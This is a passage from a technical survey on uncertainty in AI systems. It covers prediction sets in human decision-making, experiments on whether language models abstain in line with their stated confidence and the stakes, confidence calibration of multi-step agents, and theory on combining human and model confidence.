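Hullman and colleagues accept that the worst-case rule may suit some medical decisions, but argue that a set doesn't tell someone who wants the best average result what to do. It contains no information about which members are more likely. In their example, a person believes that three possible conditions, A, B and C, have probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then sees the set {B, C} with 95% coverage. There are several ways to read it:

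| Reading of the set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the set 95% and divide it in proportion to earlier beliefs | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Treat the members as equally likely and the rest as impossible | 0% | 50% | 50% |

If treatment for C is worthwhile when the probability of C is above 40%, the second reader treats the patient and the first does not. Neither reading is correct in general. The right probabilities depend on how often each condition was the true one when the model produced this same set, and few people have a record of that. Someone who already knew exactly how symptoms relate to conditions would learn nothing from the set. An expert may also know things about the patient that the model does not, and the set's stated coverage may not apply given that extra knowledge.

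The two papers are compatible, since they assume different goals. Calibrated probabilities, if available, are better to show someone who wants the best average result and has no information beyond the model's, because a set discards the differences in probability between its members. The case for showing a set is stronger when the probabilities are unreliable or the user mainly wants to avoid bad outcomes.

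### Experiments with people

Most studies of how prediction sets affect people's decisions have used classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels, so the results may not carry over to sampled texts or filtered answers. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which people got no help, a set of fixed size or a conformal set. Both kinds of set had the same coverage, so any difference in results between them would come from something other than coverage, such as the way conformal sets grow on harder cases. The paper concludes that conformal sets improve people's decisions.

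How people use the sets also matters. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which people labelled images more accurately when they had to choose from the set. In a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, some participants decided on a label first and used the set to check it, while others used the set to narrow their options before looking closely. Clinicians in a third study described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous.

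In simulations with artificial experts, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) found cases where prediction sets with higher coverage led to less accurate decisions. Suppose 60% of a doctor's patients have psoriasis, 30% have eczema and 10% have melanoma. The doctor always recognises melanoma but can only guess between the other two. A set of all three has 100% coverage, and the doctor is right 55% of the time. If the set leaves out eczema and the doctor must choose from it, coverage falls to 70% but accuracy rises to 70%.

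Giving people prediction sets can also lead to unequal outcomes for different groups, according to *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), and better average accuracy can hide this. The study tested 600 people on three classification tasks, with either no set or one of three kinds of set. Each person did 20 practice trials and 50 real ones, and learned the correct answer after each real trial.

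## Whether models and agents act on their own uncertainty

A model can also act on an estimate of its own uncertainty, for instance by declining to answer a question when it is unsure or by stopping a long task to ask for help. To do this well, its decisions must depend on how likely it is to be right, and they must change when errors would do more harm. Experiments from 2026 give better evidence that models meet the first requirement than the second.

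### Raising the penalty for errors

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten models to answer questions or abstain, and to state their confidence. They told the models that a correct answer earned 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, up to 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert-level questions; GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test; and a set of school mathematics problems. The prompt gave the penalty but not the confidence threshold it implies, so each model had to work out that, with a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above about 99% confidence.

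On HLE, raising the penalty barely changed the models' abstention rate or average stated confidence. The table gives HLE results for five of the ten models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divided each score by one plus the penalty, so a model that always abstains scores 0 and one that is always wrong scores close to −1. For the last column, software decided whether to abstain by applying the threshold rule to the model's stated confidence.

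| Model | Stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score, model decides | Score, software decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5 nano is the clearest case of a model that does not act on its confidence. It kept answering at a penalty of 10, where an answer with a 51% chance of being right loses 4.4 points on average. Qwen3-Next's decision to answer is often consistent with the 94% confidence it states, because the threshold for answering at that penalty is 91%. But its stated confidence is badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.82.

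Using software to decide whether a model answers can correct the model's failure to act on its confidence, but it cannot correct inaccurate confidence. All ten models still scored below zero on HLE when software decided, so never answering would have been better. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" they might be wrong but do not use this knowledge. The HLE results support only part of that conclusion, because the models were poorly calibrated, with ECEs from 0.47 to 0.85. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3 Flash was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.06, and letting software decide raised its average score across all penalties only from 0.366 to 0.386.

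### Changing confidence inside the model

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that confidence affects whether a model abstains. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions twice, first with four answer options and then with a fifth option to abstain. They measured confidence as the token probability of the option chosen in the first round, rescaled to improve its calibration. In the second round, they warned the model that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

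GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in the second round. Its accuracy was 69.1% on the questions it answered, compared with 63.7% on all questions in the first round. Each extra 10 points of first-round confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence predicted abstention far better than did the question's difficulty, wording or topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text.

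This correlation could have had another cause, so the researchers intervened in Gemma 3 27B, whose internal states are open to inspection. They took the difference between the model's average hidden states on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones, then added or subtracted it while the model processed new questions. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without the intervention, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

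The experiment shows that an internal signal controls abstention, but it is less clear that the signal estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstain option. The difference in hidden states may therefore reflect a tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. In a follow-up analysis, they attributed about two thirds of the effect to changes in confidence, but their measure of confidence also included the probability of the abstain option.

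In the last experiment, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o did abstain more as the threshold rose. If $c$ is its first-round confidence in percent, the fitted threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.8\,c - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction exactly would be as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold equalled its confidence ($T_{50} = c$). GPT-4o reached that point at a threshold of 46% when its confidence was 80%, and at 10% when its confidence was 60%. It responded to the threshold but abstained far too often.

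The researchers found the same general pattern in Gemma, DeepSeek-V3 and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, however, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions when it had the option.

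### What stated confidence predicts

A later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), examined what a model's stated confidence measures. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Four of the models reasoned before answering.

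Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Its AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the choice across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. For confidence based on token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

A difference like this is weak evidence by itself. Suppose a model gives the user every answer with stated confidence above 70% and withholds the rest. Stated confidence then predicts the choice perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however poorly it predicts correctness. For the four models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance.

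The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B gave a similar result. A classifier that read them just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted the model's later choice to answer or abstain (AUROC about 0.94) better than it predicted correctness (about 0.66). A user who sees "90% confident" therefore learns more about how firmly the model will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is right. Reasoning models showed the same gap in 15 of 16 cases, but this evidence is weaker because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning, which makes the token probabilities of the final answer a poor standard of comparison.

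This can be consistent with the finding of Wang and colleagues that models do not act on their stated confidence, because AUROC measures which answers a model withholds, not how many. A model that withheld its least confident 5% of answers at every penalty would have a perfect AUROC but would still lose heavily when the penalty was high.

### Following a stated threshold

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the stakes. The main tests used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. The prompt stated a threshold $t$ and a scoring rule that gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. A model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above $t$.

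At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line to the prompt, "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

With the added line, abstention was already 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions in this format, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points. Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model with a fixed belief about an answer cannot reasonably withhold it at a threshold of 50% and give it at 90%. Without the added line, the 12 models made decisions of this kind on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%.

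To test whether the models simply did not know how likely they were to be right, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained only the numbers and no question. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46 when told the probability, but its abstention on ordinary questions still rose by only 3.4 points.

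The results of these studies are compatible if a model has an internal cut-off that depends little on the stakes. Suppose a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 40%, whatever the penalty. Its confidence then determines every decision, and artificially raising that confidence would make it abstain less, as happened with Gemma. But at a penalty of 9, the model would still give answers that have a 70% chance of being right, even though they lose 2 points each on average.

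GPT-4o's behaviour shows that a model's cut-off for abstaining can move in some conditions. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold, told the model to compare its confidence with it, and offered abstention as a numbered option. Wang and colleagues stated only the penalty. Moon gave models both a threshold and a named way to abstain, but those models were much smaller. Moon also reports a later test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

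None of these studies shows how the strongest models of late 2026 behave. Wang and colleagues' models all date from 2025, and GPT-4o is from 2024. Moon's paper is from November 2026, but its largest models have 32 billion parameters. The newest model in Kumaran's study of stated confidence was Gemma 4, and that study did not vary the stakes.

### Prompting and training for abstention

Prompts can easily change how often a model abstains, but getting it to abstain according to the stakes is harder. Wang and colleagues instructed models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, which made almost no difference. Splitting the decision into steps looks more promising. Moon cites a 2025 study in which models chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score separately.

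Training has larger effects. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of $1-t$ for a correct answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It compared this with two ways of filtering the unchanged model's answers. One filter used the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, calibrated on past results. The other used a separately trained add-on (a "selector") that judged each question and answer. The table shows results on trivia questions, averaged over thresholds $t$ of 65% and 85%, which were not used in the reinforcement learning.

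| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward fixed at $t$ = 75% | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward matched to the stated $t$ | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 |
| Filter using the model's own judgement | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 |
| Filter using the selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 |

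Reinforcement learning taught the model to abstain much more often, but not to adjust to the stated threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points in the version trained with a reward that matched the threshold, and by 2.2 points in the version trained with a reward that did not. The difference in score between the two versions varied too much across training runs to show that either was better.

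The training method may explain this. It compares the reward for each sampled response with the average reward of the other responses to the same question. A correct answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6 at a threshold of 60%, or 0.1 and −0.9 at a threshold of 90%. The difference is 1 in both cases, so if every sampled response gives an answer, the comparison is the same at either threshold. The model can learn about the threshold only when some of the responses abstain.

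The selector gave the best results, since it allowed more answers than the other filter and fewer of them were wrong. But on a second question set, NQ-Open, its average score was −0.012, slightly worse than never answering. The selector was calibrated on the trivia questions, and that calibration did not transfer well to NQ-Open.

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to decide whether to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it had not seen in training, where it should have answered more. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of questions at the 75% threshold.

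A threshold applied by outside software avoids this problem, because raising it can never let more answers through. With recalibrated confidence, Moon's version answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The method still needs accurate confidence. At a threshold of 75%, it scored worse than never answering when Moon calibrated it on one question set and applied it to another with less familiar facts. An outside threshold is the more dependable choice for now for someone who has graded questions similar to the new ones. Moon also cites work in which models trained for a single high penalty beat an outside threshold, so training can be better when the stakes never change.

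### Why reliable steps need not make a reliable task

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, running commands or editing files. The sequence of steps is called a trajectory. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent gives each one a perfectly calibrated confidence of 95%. The chance that the whole task succeeds depends on whether the steps tend to fail together.

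| How failures fall | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|
| All ten steps fail on the same 5% of tasks | 95% |
| Each step fails independently of the others | 60% |
| No task has more than one failed step | 50% |

In the last case, each step fails on a different 5% of tasks, so half the tasks fail in total. The confidence in each step is equally well calibrated in all three cases, so no test of single steps could tell them apart. If step $t$ succeeds with probability $p_t$, the limits are

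$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \sum_t (1-p_t)\right) \ \le\ \Pr(\text{all steps succeed})\ \le\ \min_t p_t$$

For two steps, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives an exact formula. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their results,

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two steps each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 90.3% when the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho = 0$ and 91.7% when $\rho = 0.3$. For longer tasks, multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the right result only if each is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. This is hard to estimate late in a task because few trajectories get that far without a failure.

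The paper measured this dependence in two settings. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores, a step was more likely to succeed if all the earlier ones had, so multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated the success rate for the whole task. On short chains of questions, multiplying the agents' stated confidences overestimated the success rate, because the agents were overconfident at each step. For example, if an agent states 99% confidence for each of ten steps that really succeed 95% of the time, the product is 90% instead of 60%. The two errors are in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out.

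All of these calculations assume that one failed step ruins the task. An agent that notices a failed command and tries again can still succeed, so its chance of finishing may be higher than calculated.

### Reading confidence at checkpoints

A more direct approach is to estimate the whole task's chance of success at several points along the way and compare these estimates with the final results. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* proposes calculating the ECE this way at a series of checkpoints. Each checkpoint should be assessed separately, because errors at different checkpoints can cancel out when pooled. Suppose 100 agents state 60% confidence at step 5 and 70 of them succeed, while another 100 state 60% at step 40 and 50 succeed. Across all 200, the average confidence and the success rate are both 60%, so the pooled ECE is zero, even though the first group is underconfident by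 10 points and the second is overconfident by 10.

The paper's experiments covered four models and tasks of up to 50 steps. Pooling the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. The step count can be informative because an agent still working after 40 steps may well be struggling. Late checkpoints also describe only the tasks that took a long time, which may be unusually hard.

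### Predicting success on coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger errors. Three models attempted 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes to several files of a real project. A second agent based on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt. This agent could read the code but not run it.

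| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not help the agents separate good attempts from bad ones. For all three models, estimates made beforehand had a slightly higher AUROC than those made after seeing the code, though the differences were within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an exact setting name that it could not look up. After reading the proposed code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

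Claude's confidence often fell during an attempt, but the drop did not predict failure. Its average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% three-quarters of the way through, and the drop was slightly larger in attempts that went on to succeed than in those that failed. An operator who stopped the agent when its confidence fell would therefore have stopped attempts that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going to fail.

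Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer pointed out that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the change 25%. For Claude and Gemini, the new prompt seemed to lower confidence more on failed attempts than on successful ones, but the sample was too small to be sure.

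For GPT, the prompt lowered confidence by about the same amount on working and failed attempts, so it did not help distinguish them. Recalibrating against past results improved calibration far more, giving an ECE of 0.01. But the AUROC would still be 0.58, so GPT's reviewer would resemble Flat, the invented model that gives every answer the same confidence. If a working fix gains 1 point and a broken one loses 9, someone who accepted all of GPT's code would score 35 − 585 = −550. After recalibration, they would reject almost everything and score about zero, but most of the 35 working fixes would go unused.

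### When confidence becomes informative

In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), agents judged their own work much better, but only at the final step. Five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answered hard questions by searching the web and reading pages. They were allowed up to 80 tool calls and stated their confidence at every step. At the final step, stated confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all of them were still below 0.70.

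Li and colleagues' proposed explanation is that agents keep changing direction. An agent looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador might begin with the ambassador clue, give up, and then search for a Nobel laureate the headmaster had taught. Confidence in the first search is a poor predictor of whether the final answer is correct if the agent later abandons that search. On one question set, 87% of trajectories contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

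The agents' confidence scores distinguished successes from failures well, but they were too high. The agents succeeded about 31% of the time, while their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end. Anyone setting a confidence threshold for such an agent has to base it on the agent's past results.

Suppose an operator uses these signals to screen 100 agents, of which 62 fail, the average failure rate in the study. If the operator stopped every agent whose confidence was below 80% at the halfway point, they would stop about 38 of the 62 failures and 18 of the 38 successes. If they waited until the end and rejected answers with confidence below 90%, they would reject about 47 of the 62 failures and only 6 successes. Even so, about 15 of the 47 accepted answers would be wrong, which is too many if errors are serious.

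Li and colleagues then compared two ways of intervening when an agent's confidence was low. The first made the agent pause and reconsider whenever its confidence fell below 80% during the task. The second let the agent finish, then made it start again if its final confidence was below 90%, with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three question sets.

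Confidence halfway through a task was more useful when the task involved typing commands into a computer. Three models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the midpoint and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Commands change files and settings, so an early mistake tends to persist, whereas an agent can abandon a web search without lasting effects.

These results are much better than those of Kaddour and colleagues, although both studies include programming work. One likely reason is that Li's agents rated their own work after seeing what their commands did, while Kaddour's reviewers could only read the code. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison does not show how much running the code would help.

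### Deciding whether to ask, check or stop

Even a perfect estimate of the chance of failure would not tell an agent what to do. It also needs to know whether intervening now would change the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* takes up a measure of this called intervention advantage, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2026. If $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $i$ is a possible intervention and $U$ is the final payoff, including the cost of intervening, then

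$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do } i,\ h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue},\ h]$$

The agent should choose the intervention with the largest advantage, or continue if none is above zero.

Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 9 and stopping earns 0. In four situations, the agent has the same well-founded 80% chance of success. Asking the user or checking a fact loses 0.2 points, but raises the chance of success to 98% if it addresses the real problem. The table shows the expected score for each choice.

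| Source of the risk | Continue | Ask the user | Check a fact | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request is ambiguous | −1.0 | **0.6** | −1.2 | 0 |
| The agent is unsure of a fact | −1.0 | −1.2 | **0.6** | 0 |
| The task may be beyond the agent | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 | **0** |
| An email that may be wrong has already gone out | **−1.0** | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

The best choice differs in every row, although the agent's confidence is always 80%. Under a rule based only on confidence, the agent would stop each time, because 80% is below the 90% threshold for a penalty of 9. In the first two rows, it would give up 0.6 points that it could have gained by asking a question or searching. In the last row, stopping would make things worse, since the agent could not recall the email and would also lose the point for finishing the task.

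Timing therefore matters as much as accuracy. The agent in the last row needed its warning before it sent the email. Waiting can provide better evidence about whether something is wrong, as it did for Li's web searches, but waiting is safe only while the agent can still undo its actions. An agent could search freely and judge its answer at the end, but check before it deletes a file or makes a payment.

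Some methods already use uncertainty to trigger a particular intervention. The survey describes KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that builds a prediction set of plausible plans and asks a person for help if the set is too large. Handing over a decision is worthwhile only if the person's expected loss, plus any loss from asking, is lower than the agent's expected loss. An agent should therefore hand over a task that the person would do much better, even if it is confident, and keep one that the person would probably get wrong, even if it is unsure.

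To estimate intervention advantage, a developer would need to run the agent many times from the same point, with and without the intervention, and compare the results. Past success rates are not enough because they show only what happened after the choice the agent made. Li and colleagues make a similar comparison of pausing and restarting for whole policies, but their result is an average over many tasks, so an agent cannot use it to decide what to do at a particular step. According to the survey, the field still lacks standard methods and benchmarks for estimating intervention advantage.

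## Combining a model's confidence with human judgement

When an agent hands over a decision or a chatbot shows its confidence, the user usually has information that the model lacks. A doctor can see how a patient moves and hear what worries them. The swap-regret guarantee applies only to users who act on the model's confidence alone, so it does not cover this doctor. A calibrated model that gives a set of answers 80% confidence could be right on 95% of the ones the doctor finds plausible and only 30% of the ones the doctor doubts. The doctor needs both of these figures, but overall calibration does not provide them.

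### When deferring to the more confident party fails

In this invented example, a model and a person each give either 80% or 40% as the probability that the answer to a question is "yes".

| Model's probability of yes | Person's probability of yes | Questions | Answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50 | 48 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 30 | 16 |

The model and the person are both perfectly calibrated. The model gives an 80% probability of yes on 60 questions, and the answer is yes for 48 of them. It gives 40% on the other 40, and the answer is yes for 16 of them. The same is true of the person. If each answers yes whenever their probability is above 50%, each gets 72 of the 100 questions right.

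Following the more confident of the two, the model or the person, gets only 62 questions right overall, because it gives the wrong answer on all 20 questions where they disagree. On those questions, one puts the probability of yes at 80% and the other at 40%. The rule answers yes because 80% is further from 50% than 40% is. Averaging the two probabilities gives 60%, which is also a yes, so it makes the same mistakes.

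Someone who had the whole table could do much better. They would answer no when the two parties disagree and yes when both say 40%, and would get 84 questions right. The two probabilities therefore contain useful information, but knowing that they are calibrated is not enough to work out how to extract it.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that every fixed rule for combining calibrated predictions has this weakness unless it essentially always follows the same party. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the situation. This is a low bar, since the usual hope is to beat the most accurate one. Their theorem states that a reliable rule must always follow one particular party, except when another party is completely certain. (If the chosen party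 says exactly 50%, the rule can give either answer but must always give the same one.)

The proof builds a situation in which a given rule fails. Suppose a rule sometimes overrules the person, and answers yes when the model says 80% and the person says 40%. Consider three kinds of cases:

| Kind | Cases | Answer | Model's probability of yes | Person's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | No | 80% | 40% |
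| B | 24 | Yes | 80% | 100% |
| C | 4 | Yes | 100% | 40% |

The model cannot distinguish A from B, and 24 of the 30 cases in those two groups are yes, so its 80% estimate is calibrated. The person cannot distinguish A from C, and 4 of the 10 cases in those two groups are yes, so the 40% estimate is also calibrated. The rule gets all six A cases wrong. The model gets only those six wrong, and the person gets only the four C cases wrong. The rule is therefore no better than the model and worse than the person.

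Unless the rule always follows the model, it must also overrule the model for some combination of probabilities. On a second set of cases, built the same way around that combination, the rule is less accurate than the model and no more accurate than the person. On a mixture of the two sets, the rule is less accurate than both the person and the model. The same construction works for any number of parties.

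Certainty is an exception because it leaves no room for cases like A. If a calibrated model gives a probability of 100%, every such case is a yes, and nothing the person knows can change that. A probability of 95% is not enough, since the remaining 5% could be exactly the cases in which the person disagrees. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest that one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious errors.

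The theorem shows that a bad situation exists for every such rule, but not that bad situations are common. It also depends on measuring performance by the number of right and wrong answers. Under squared error, averaging the probabilities never gives a worse score than the less accurate party's. In the example with 100 questions, averaging improves the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.184, even though the number of right answers falls from 72 to 62.

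### Human-aligned confidence

Combining a person's confidence with a model's is difficult partly because of how people can reasonably be expected to use the two numbers. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person who acts at one pair of confidence levels would also act if either level were higher. For example, a doctor who treats a patient when both doctor and model are 70% confident that treatment will help would also treat if both were 80% confident.

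This is sensible behaviour, but it rules out the best policy in the example with 100 questions, which is to answer yes when both confidences are 40% and no when either is 80%. A person whom higher confidence never moves from yes to no can get at most 82 questions right, instead of 84. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations of this kind, even if the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true chance of a yes. The problem can persist even when the model's confidence is the exact probability given all the model's information, because the person has other information.

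Their remedy is human-aligned confidence. Let $b$ be the model's confidence that the outcome will occur, $h$ the person's confidence before seeing $b$, and $y = 1$ if the outcome occurs. The model's confidence is perfectly aligned if

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid b, h) \le \Pr(y = 1 \mid b', h') \quad \text{whenever } b \le b' \text{ and } h \le h'$$

so that higher values never mean a lower chance of the outcome. The table of 100 questions violates this condition badly. When the person says 40% and the model's confidence rises from 40% to 80%, the true chance of a yes falls from 53% to zero.

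With perfect alignment, some policy that never penalises higher confidence is the best possible. If alignment fails by a small amount $\alpha$, some such policy still comes close. With a payoff of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, it loses at most $2.5\alpha$ per decision on average. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so the person still has to find it.

Multicalibration can provide the alignment, if the groups are the levels of the person's own confidence. A developer collects past cases, sorts them by what the person said before seeing the model's number, and recalibrates the model within each group. In the example, this gives the following numbers:

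| Person said | Model's original number | Model's new number |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 96% |
| 80% | 40% | 0% |
| 40% | 80% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 53% |

A user who answers yes whenever the new number is above 50% gets 84 questions right. The model's number already reflects the person's confidence, so the person no longer has to work out how to combine the two. This method requires people to state their confidence first, and the developer needs enough graded cases at every confidence level.

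Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also examined 15,063 predictions that 471 people made with AI advice in an earlier study, on four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes from census data. People with advice separated the two outcomes better than the AI's confidence alone only on the cities task, which had the fewest violations of alignment. On the paintings task, the AUROC was 0.87 for the AI alone, 0.73 for people alone and 0.82 for people with advice. These results fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because there were only four tasks, which differed in many other ways.

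### The card-game experiment

A more direct test varied the alignment while keeping the AI almost the same. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 703 people for *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Of these, 401 played a card game in four groups and 302 supplied data for recalibration. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, and the game picked one card from the pile at random. Players stated how confident they were that the card was red and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. They gained a point if their final guess was correct and lost a point if it was wrong.

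The AI was calibrated by design, because each confidence level had two piles, one with more red cards than the AI's number implied and one with fewer by the same amount. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which 21 cards were visible. In the least aligned group, piles redder than the AI's number implied tended to show too few red cards, and less red piles tended to show too many. In a second group the bias was reversed, and in a third there was no bias. A fourth group saw cards chosen as in the least aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated its AI against players' confidence.

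| Group | Largest alignment error | ECE of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Least aligned | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Least aligned, after recalibration | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| Opposite bias | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| No bias | 0.06 | 0.055 |

The researchers measured how often the final guess matched the more common colour in the pile. When a player's first guess was the less common colour, players in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the correct colour than players in the least aligned group. The AI had a lower ECE in the least aligned group than in the other two, so better calibration did not make it more useful.

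However, the groups also saw different cards, so the 15 points may partly reflect how misleading the cards were. The recalibrated group is a better comparison because its cards were chosen in the same way as the least aligned group's. In that comparison the improvement was about 2 points, and the evidence for it was strong when the first guess was right but weak when the guess was wrong. The theoretical limit for players who respond sensibly to higher confidence barely differed between groups. Alignment therefore seems to have affected how well people used the AI's confidence more than how well they could have done with it.

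### Learning faster under alignment

Alignment may also make a good policy easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, consider someone who makes $T$ decisions and finds out the true outcome after each one. Regret here is the total payoff lost compared with the best policy. If there are $|H|$ levels of human confidence and $|B|$ levels of AI confidence, then for any way of learning there is a situation in which the regret is at least of the order

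$$\sqrt{|H| \cdot |B| \cdot T}$$

With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps it to the order of

$$\sqrt{|H| \cdot T \log T}$$

If a learner has four levels of confidence and the AI has 13, then without alignment the learner has to learn the right decision for each of 52 combinations. With alignment, the chance of the outcome never falls as the AI's confidence rises, so the learner needs only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence, however many levels the AI has.

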